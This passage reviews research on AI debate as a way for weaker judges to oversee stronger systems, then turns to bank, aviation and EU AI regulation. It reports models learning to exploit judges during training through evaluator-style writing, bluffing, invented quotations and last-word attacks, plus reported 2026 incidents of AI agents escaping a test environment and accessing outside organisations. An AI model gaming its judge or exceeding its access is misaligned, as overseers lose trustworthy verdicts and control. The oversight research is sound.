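On code and logic, judges scored 14 to 16 points higher in macro-F1 after debate than after consultancy in three pairings, and about the same in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code shrank to about 7 points. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, with approvals down 7 to 10 percentage points in the three pairings where debate helped. In those pairings, judges rejected about as many correct solutions after debate as after consultancy.

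Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. The smaller gpt-oss model included its own check of the solution in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

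A single critique gave judges nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the first critique agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who read the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one. If this holds more widely, a regulator could get most of the value of a debate from one competent critic.

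In mathematics, debate beat consultancy significantly in two of the three pairings, but this comparison makes debate look more helpful than it was. All three judges did worse with consultancy than when they saw the answer alone, because the proposer's defence led them to approve wrong solutions. Compared with the answer alone, full debate raised the larger Qwen pair's score by about 5 points, made no difference for gpt-oss, and lowered the weakest judge's score.

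A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, since it gives higher scores to balanced verdicts even when they are random. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who approves half at random scores 0.5, and one who approves 90 percent at random scores about 0.4. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the larger Qwen pair on code, this effect could explain only about 1 of the 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right solutions a judge approves minus the share of wrong ones it approves, which is zero for any judge who guesses. Debate still beat consultancy significantly by this measure in five of the eight pairings.

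A more serious concern is that the judges may have just followed the critic instead of using the arguments. In the three successful pairings from May, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. In the June update, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably just "rubber stamping" much of the time. Deferring to a better-informed critic raises accuracy as long as the critic is trying to be right. Nobody told these critics to mislead the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a critic tried to.

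### People who start out wrong

Unlike judges in the science-fiction experiments, who began with no opinion about the stories, a juror or regulator often already has an opinion about a product. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs, using 507 people and ten scientific topics that most people know little about.

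For each topic, participants first answered a question about a general belief, such as whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered one about a more specific claim, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded unsuccessful research. The ban is real, but someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the second answer. Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again.

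Among 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group of 80 who questioned a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate group started below 50 percent because the researchers had made sure that about half its members held the false general belief, and the wrong answers were designed to appeal to those members. Members who held the belief were right only 20 percent of the time at first, compared with 62 percent for the others.

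A final accuracy of 57.6 percent on a question with two possible answers is modest. If all 92 people had guessed at random after the debate, their accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent, which is more than half of the measured gain. With so few people, the result is also statistically compatible with a true accuracy of 50 percent. The pattern of changes is better evidence that debate had an effect. Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and only four did the reverse. Even the group that started with the correct general belief improved from 62 to 70 percent, whereas random guessing would have lowered its accuracy.

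The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the 9-point difference between the groups' final accuracies could be due to chance. The difference in confidence is more worrying. Among people who had questioned a consultant, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they were no more accurate. After a debate, it rose from 58 to 68.

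Another group of 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58 percent of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance, so the result only weakly suggests that they had learned something general about the topic.

The unfamiliar topics probably made these beliefs easier to change. Salman Rahman and colleagues studied firmer beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19 and climate change and sorted judges into mainstream and sceptical groups. Debate beat consultancy there too. Carro and colleagues report that people improved more in their study than in Rahman's, but Carro's participants also started out less accurate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that debate helps less when people care about the subject.

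### Model judges hold on to their mistakes

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, possibly by chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 percent. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

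To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some models to hold the false general belief. After debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges told to hold the true belief rose from 91 to 93 percent, and that of judges told to hold the false one fell from 13 to 8 percent, although neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges told to hold the false belief improved from 4 to 20 percent. These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they weigh arguments, because the prompt asked them both to keep to an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason.

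### Adding more judges

Using several judges might reduce the effect of individual mistakes. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. Majority verdicts were correct 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. This was the best result of any method for human judges, but it beat simple majority voting by only two groups out of 72.

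Majority voting amplifies individual judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 58 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 62 percent of the time. If each is right only 41 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 37 percent. A panel is therefore most useful after something else, such as a debate, has made its members more accurate than chance.

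When people discussed the debate afterwards in groups of two to four, their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. These groups had at most ten minutes, and real juries deliberate for much longer, so this doesn't show that jury deliberation is useless.

Panels of models gained even less. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve significantly by voting after a debate, and expanding the panel to seven made no reliable difference. When Carro and colleagues required three copies to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. A copy in the minority often gave way to the majority, and did so more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Goldman's argument about experts who follow one another applies here, since a second copy of a model adds little independent evidence. In panels of seven that mixed different models,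 discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. But the researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so it's unclear which kind of diversity helped.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) also found little benefit from panels. They tested 16 small models on marking answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single model agreed with the answer key about 90 percent of the time. Voting by three of the top models added 0.06 percentage points, and discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried. The judges could see the correct answer, which makes the task much easier than overseeing a stronger party. But if models make the same mistakes even with an answer key, there's little reason to expect their mistakes to cancel out on harder questions.

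### Letting the experts settle it

Debaters may waste effort defending positions they would willingly drop. Jiang, Chen and colleagues presented a method called disagreement resolution at a machine learning conference in July 2026, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that disagree look for the specific point on which their answers depend, and after each exchange, either can adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides.

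The dataset contains 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The table shows average accuracy across two pairs of strong models and two weak judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate strong model alone | 64.6% |

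Judges were more than twice as accurate with debate as without help, but the debates apparently taught them nothing about which side to believe. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have got 50 percent by picking between them at random. Reading two separate arguments helped judges more than reading a debate between the two models.

Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed little to the result. The two models reached agreement on at least 96 percent of questions, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always believing the better model would have been slightly more accurate, but the judge would need to know which model was better, and disagreement resolution doesn't require that.

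The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A developer with money at stake could refuse to concede anything, or could persuade an honest but less confident expert to give in. In the second case, the judge would see an agreement with no sign that anything was wrong.

### As the gap widens

None of these judges faced a party vastly more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the capability gap grows, using debate and three other games. They measured the gap in Elo, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 10 games out of 11. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games at the same gap, according to Elasky and colleagues' summary, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen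 system became stronger.

Other experiments suggest that stronger debaters can help judges. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from stronger debaters, especially when nothing was hidden from the judge.

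These findings are compatible, because in Khan's experiment both debaters improved together and the judge could always rely on genuine quotations. A stronger honest debater would find the decisive passage more often, and the judge could read it without any extra skill. When the evidence itself is hard to understand, a stronger debater may find a better argument that the judge still can't follow. A debate protocol that works for a regulator today therefore needs retesting when the systems improve, because the people judging the debates will probably have changed very little.

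## Does debate still work when the debaters learn to exploit the judge?

In most of these experiments, the debaters were people or AI systems that researchers had simply told to argue. The original proposal was to train AI systems on the judge's verdicts over many debates. A system trained this way learns whatever wins debates, so if the judge makes predictable mistakes, it can learn to cause them. Researchers call this judge hacking or judge exploitation.

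### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes a judge's random mistakes from systematic ones. If the judge is usually right, a majority vote over repeated verdicts cancels out most random mistakes. But if the judge always believes the longer argument, 25 verdicts on the same question will repeat the same mistake 25 times, so a protocol needs some other defence against systematic error.

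Training makes a judge's systematic errors matter more, because debaters repeat what has won before. Suppose a judge approves 20 percent of ordinary wrong solutions, but 95 percent of those written in an authoritative style. If only 1 percent of wrong solutions have that style at first, the judge approves about 21 percent of all wrong solutions. If training raises the share with that style to 80 percent, the judge approves 80 percent of all wrong solutions. The judge hasn't changed, but a test before training would have greatly underestimated how often it approves wrong solutions afterward.

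In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked whether any argument could correct a judge who already believed a false statement. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. They added that promises and threats could work if the judge believed them, even if the debater couldn't carry them out. The problem also arises without an opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that training a model on its own verdicts fails because those verdicts don't reliably indicate whether an answer is correct.

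### One weak spot is enough

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win when the protocol keeps splitting a claim, as in the repeated halving of the 20 million chat logs. As Carro and colleagues explain, Voudouris and his co-authors think the judge's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the worst claims a debater can steer the debate towards.

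Suppose the judge mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmless chat logs for a safety failure, perhaps because the user was discussing a crime novel. The judge is 99.9 percent accurate on harmless logs but still misjudges about 20,000 of them. A dishonest challenger can agree with an honest developer about every log except one of those 20,000. The halving then leads the judge to that log, and the judge rules for the challenger.

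### Four ways to sway a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far rhetoric can sway human judges, using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, two AIs that had the full story accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and a person who hadn't read the story decided between them. The innocent suspect was the one readers of the story had been most inclined to think guilty.

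For each of four stories, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, or 68 debates in all. In each altered debate, one side used one of four tactics: an early framing meant to anchor the judge's view, extra length, logical fallacies, or professional-sounding jargon. The side accusing the real culprit used the tactic in half of the altered debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the rest. The researchers told both sides not to invent facts.

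The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. About 59 percent of people would choose the side using a tactic if the two sides were otherwise evenly matched. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and none was statistically significant. Only about a fifth of the participants saw each tactic, so the lack of significance is poor evidence that any of the four is harmless.

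Liu and colleagues also selected debates in which the tactic was likely to sway the judge. Six language models first judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the tactic and none moved away. They regenerated the others. This selection probably made the effect larger than it would be for untested rhetoric. But the result is still relevant, because training debaters on verdicts also selects for arguments that persuade the judge, and does so over many more attempts.

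More importantly, the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the tactic, so the opponent never had a chance to object to the jargon or point out the fallacy. Such rebuttals are the main protection that debate is supposed to provide.

The 8.6-point advantage goes to whichever side uses the tactic, so it doesn't by itself lower accuracy. In an evenly matched dispute, people would be right about 59 percent of the time when the honest side used a tactic and 41 percent when the dishonest side did, which averages to 50 percent. Accuracy falls only if dishonest debaters use such tactics more often or more effectively than honest ones. The experiment can't show whether they would, because the researchers told the debaters which tactics to use. It also had no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt accuracy.

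People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may be another weakness that debaters could exploit, but each figure comes from only two stories, and differences in the strength of their evidence may explain part of the gap.

About 30 percent of people could say afterwards which side had used a tactic. These people chose that side 48 percent of the time, while everyone else chose it 63 percent of the time. Noticing the tactic may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it manipulative.

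### Training against a weaker judge

To find out whether debaters discover such weaknesses on their own, researchers have to train them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters against copies of themselves. The judges couldn't see the text under discussion, so the debaters could help the judges by quoting it.

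Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) removed that advantage in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by using competition-style mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

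In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who argued against the solution and earned the share of votes against it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version, which rewarded the model for being right.

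The judge's score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no correlation with the truth. Like macro-F1, it shows when a judge approves too much. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves 63 of those and 6 wrong ones is 87 percent accurate and has a coefficient of 0.69. If the judge later approves 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 72 percent, but the coefficient falls to 0.20.

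In the single-player version, the model's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell. The model's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The model had learned to write as if it were another participant in the evaluation. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

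With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak. On problems outside the training set, that peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the single player and 77.3 percent for the model trained on true answers. The researchers summarise this as the share of the gap that debate recovered:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

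This 45 percent compares only the peak of each version, so it doesn't mean debate prevented 45 percent of the exploitation. The gain at the peak is about 2 points and comes from four debate runs, three single-player runs and one run with true answers. Debate's stability is more useful in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and could easily keep training a single-player model until it was much worse.

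When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems for training, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the single-player model's ability to persuade the judge carried over better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the question. If so, a model could learn to exploit a judge from a few examples.

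### The critic can cheat too

A critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The main results come from critics limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

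Instructions to be honest didn't help much. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic was rewarded only for votes against the solution, and late in training it rarely conceded. The incentives could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly instead, because that was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently from one that was merely told to.

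The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge often believed it. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic brought the model's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the extra round showed no benefit in preliminary tests.

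In a separate experiment, they used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So the critic could recognise mistakes but had trouble convincing this judge of them. A more capable critic wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

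### Better solutions, worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment and got a less reassuring result. The solver became more accurate, and with the weaker of two judges it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the solver at first, then attack the solution in its final statement, when nobody could reply.

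The solver could keep improving because training compared several attempts at the same problem. If a judge approves 10 percent of correct solutions and only 5 percent of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns more reward on average. That is enough for a developer who wants a better mathematics model and can discard the critic after training. But a court or regulator has to rely on the verdict itself, and this judge, much like the mock jurors who heard opposing experts, had become more sceptical without getting better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

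| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the untrained Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard for the model at first | Mostly within the model's ability at first |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Last word | Critic, or solver in the version with a reply | Critic |
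| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One for each version and judge |
| Verdicts during training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Increasingly rejected correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Wells's model could already solve most of them, which they think led Wells's team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so exaggerating may be its best way to earn reward. Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. But the critic also had the last word in DeepMind's main debates, where the verdicts stayed reliable, so having the last word can't be the whole explanation. The shorter limit and the more capable judge probably helped, though nobody has tested these differences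 separately.

### Protecting the judge

Word limits are the easiest safeguard to enforce, because a program can apply them without understanding the argument. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits probably kept critics from making some useful points. Limits also don't stop a debater from making a short argument that relies on jargon or a false framing.

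Letting the honest side reply gives it a chance to expose a bluff. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, studied a substitute for training that needs less compute, in which a model produces many arguments and the researchers keep those that do best with the judge. Where this led to exploitation of the judge, more rounds of debate reduced it. In the longer debates in the Wells experiment, the solver did reply, but the critic then spoke again unopposed. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements simultaneously and giving a critic a large penalty if the solver can show that an objection is spurious. The penalty would still depend on somebody recognising a spurious objection, which the judge in their experiment failed to do.

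Developers might avoid the problem by not training the critic. Gould and colleagues found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In preliminary tests at DeepMind, however, debate with a fixed critic did no better than using no critic. The two teams used different tasks and methods, so it is unclear when a critic needs to learn.

A program or an assistant could check for some exploits. If a critic calls a solution correct in one turn and wrong in the next, the judge can demand a reason for the change. With the weakened judge, DeepMind's critic routinely made up quotations. Software can detect these by searching the solution for the quoted text, just as it checked quotations in the experiments with hidden stories. A judge can also hear the same debate twice with the speaking order reversed, and distrust any verdict that changes. None of these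 checks will catch a wrong argument that is consistent and quotes the solution accurately.

Human judges may also need help deciding what to look at. In the detective experiment, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others who gave explanations. This is only a correlation, and some stories may have had clearer physical evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide, but such prompts can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of human oversight and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

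Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries because a tactic that sways one judge may fail with another who doesn't share the same weakness. Carro and colleagues' tests of mixed panels offer some support, but the debaters hadn't trained against those panels. If three judges each have a different weakness, a debater who exploits one weakness wins only one vote, but a debater could exploit two in a long enough speech. Diverse judges may therefore work better with a word limit.

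A developer can also monitor the judge by mixing questions with known answers into training and stopping when the judge's score on them falls. Both mathematics experiments detected exploitation by checking verdicts against known answers. This check is harder for a question such as whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers. The nearest equivalent might be past cases where the facts later came out, but there are few of those, and trained debaters might recognise them.

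## How can a regulator supervise a firm that knows more than it does?

A regulator, like the committee supervising Google, deals with a company for years, so it can compare the company's claims with what happened later. Bank and nuclear regulators make unusually heavy use of this long relationship, and some researchers want AI regulators to do the same.

### Fixed rules and continuous supervision

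Under fixed rules, a legislature or agency writes down in advance what companies must do, and inspectors check whether they did it. A small staff can enforce such rules, and companies know what is required of them. But a company that knows exactly what the inspector will look at can prepare for that and neglect everything else. If a rule had required the older of OpenAI's two self-harm tests, GPT-4o would have passed with a perfect score.

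Continuous supervision gives officials a standing right to information and wide discretion over what to ask for and how to respond. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. Banks of that size send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The supervisors also meet everyone from directors to specialists. They mostly examine how the bank manages its risks, and check the raw data when an answer looks wrong. Most of this is confidential, because a bank won't discuss its weaknesses freely if its depositors will find out about them.

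The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, where they can watch repairs and walk into the control room unannounced. Physical presence matters less when the evidence is digital, and British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. A supervisor of AI firms might need to visit them only to examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, since a second copy elsewhere would give thieves another target.

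In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper for the research group GovAI, Wills (2025) treats supervision as a last resort because it gives officials a lot of power with limited accountability. Wills considers it justified only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials such discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. Wills thinks supervising the leading AI developers meets all three conditions, and would let supervisors block, delay, change or reverse the release of a model.

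There are good reasons to supervise AI companies directly instead of relying on fixed rules. The technology changes faster than regulators can rewrite rules, companies have a lot to gain from gaming a predictable test, and there are few enough leading developers for a regulator to give each its own team. The comparison with banks and nuclear reactors is imperfect because those industries have accepted measures of risk and decades of failures to learn from. AI safety has no agreed measure, which makes fixed rules hard to write but also gives a supervisor less to check a company's answers against.

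A supervisor that knows about a problem may still fail to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its staff had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find.

### When banks measure their own risk

A regulator with too few experts could leave the technical work to the company and check only the company's method. Bank regulators tried this on a large scale under an international agreement called Basel II. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. From 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and they could do so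 only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these estimates with actual defaults, using the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the sample adopted the new approach. Those 45 moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new approach and some under the old. The banks estimated the risk of default for every loan, but the estimate affected capital only for loans that had already moved. In 2008, 51,332 lending relationships had moved to the new approach and 14,713 had not.

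| 2008 to 2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Borrowers defaulted more often than predicted in all five years on loans where the bank's estimate affected capital. On the other loans, the banks' predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards, so the recession alone can't explain the difference. Differences between borrowers can't explain it either, because when two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, the estimate that affected capital was 22 to 29 percent lower than the one that didn't.

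Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by about €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Banks that were short of capital and had more to gain from underestimating the risk also underestimated it more.

None of this required fraud, and Behn and colleagues don't allege any. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when the rules began to apply to those loans, but the bias was worse in loans made just after the reform than in loans made just before it. The approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest, so an examiner who tested only the ranking would have been impressed and missed that the predicted default rates were too low.

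A supervisor can catch a bank's underestimate of risk without understanding its model, by comparing predictions with outcomes. If the bank predicts that 1.8 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default, 250 defaults instead of 180 are a clear warning. Serious AI accidents have so far been too rare for this kind of check. If a developer estimates the yearly chance of one at 1 percent when it is really 2 percent, there is still an 82 percent chance of ten years without an accident, so a clean record can't show that the estimate was wrong. An AI supervisor would have to learn mostly from smaller incidents and near misses.

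### Boeing's part in approving the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates even more, authorising employees of aircraft manufacturers to check on its behalf that a design meets safety rules. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen staff. The arrangement lets the FAA use engineers who know the aircraft, but Boeing pays them.

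Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. During development, Boeing had increased the furthest the software could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US transportation department's inspector general later found that the FAA's own flight-test staff knew of this change but key certification engineers did not.

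The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions.

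US passenger airlines went nine years, from 2009 to 2018, without an accident that killed a passenger, while the FAA was delegating much of this work. That is good evidence that delegation can work for familiar technology, where the regulator already knows what to ask. But MCAS was an unfamiliar use of software that Boeing described as an extension of an older system. In December 2020, Congress passed a reform that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and banned companies from interfering with it.

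In Germany the banks' incentives distorted the numbers, and at Boeing people who knew a worrying fact didn't pass it on. Approving a method or a list of trusted employees does little to prevent either problem. A supervisor also needs to see results the company didn't choose to present and to question the engineers directly.

### What AI regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers over AI developers in Europe or the United States, which it could use from 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or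 €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights, and for tools to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which should stop the company from learning the test questions and preparing for them next time. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous twelve months.

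A scientific panel helps the European Commission with its gap in understanding. The Commission recruited 60 independent experts, mostly from universities, for two-year terms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of them can issue an alert that a model poses a serious risk, which lets the Commission use its powers. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control.

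The AI Office prefers to start by talking to firms. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first choice and describes its formal powers as a fallback. Bank supervisors work in much the same way. Dialogue can get information faster than a legal order, but outsiders can't tell whether the office is asking hard questions.

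According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In September a Commission spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far the office is publicly known to have used only its power to request information.

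Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are testing that power. An OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The formal requests were a sensible use of the power because the companies had chosen what to hand over the first time.

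American states require much less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, both cover a developer's internal use of its models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares them with the EU's rules as they stood in January 2026. The table adds the EU's 2026 rules on access and its reporting deadlines, which come from a voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed.

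| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine information on internal use | The developer's general safety framework | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to examine the model | Yes | No | No |
| Developers must identify themselves | Yes, for the most advanced models | No | Yes |

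Under the two state laws, officials receive a company's summary of its risks but not the test results behind it, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to verify the summary. A regulator in that position knows less than the German bank supervisors did, because the supervisors at least found out which borrowers defaulted.

### Systems that never leave the company

Once a company releases a model, outsiders start producing evidence about it. Customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about its failures. Outsiders produce no such evidence about a model that only employees use, so a regulator may not know the model exists.

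AI models used only inside a company can be more dangerous than released ones. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. It may also change every week, with no release date to prompt a new safety assessment.

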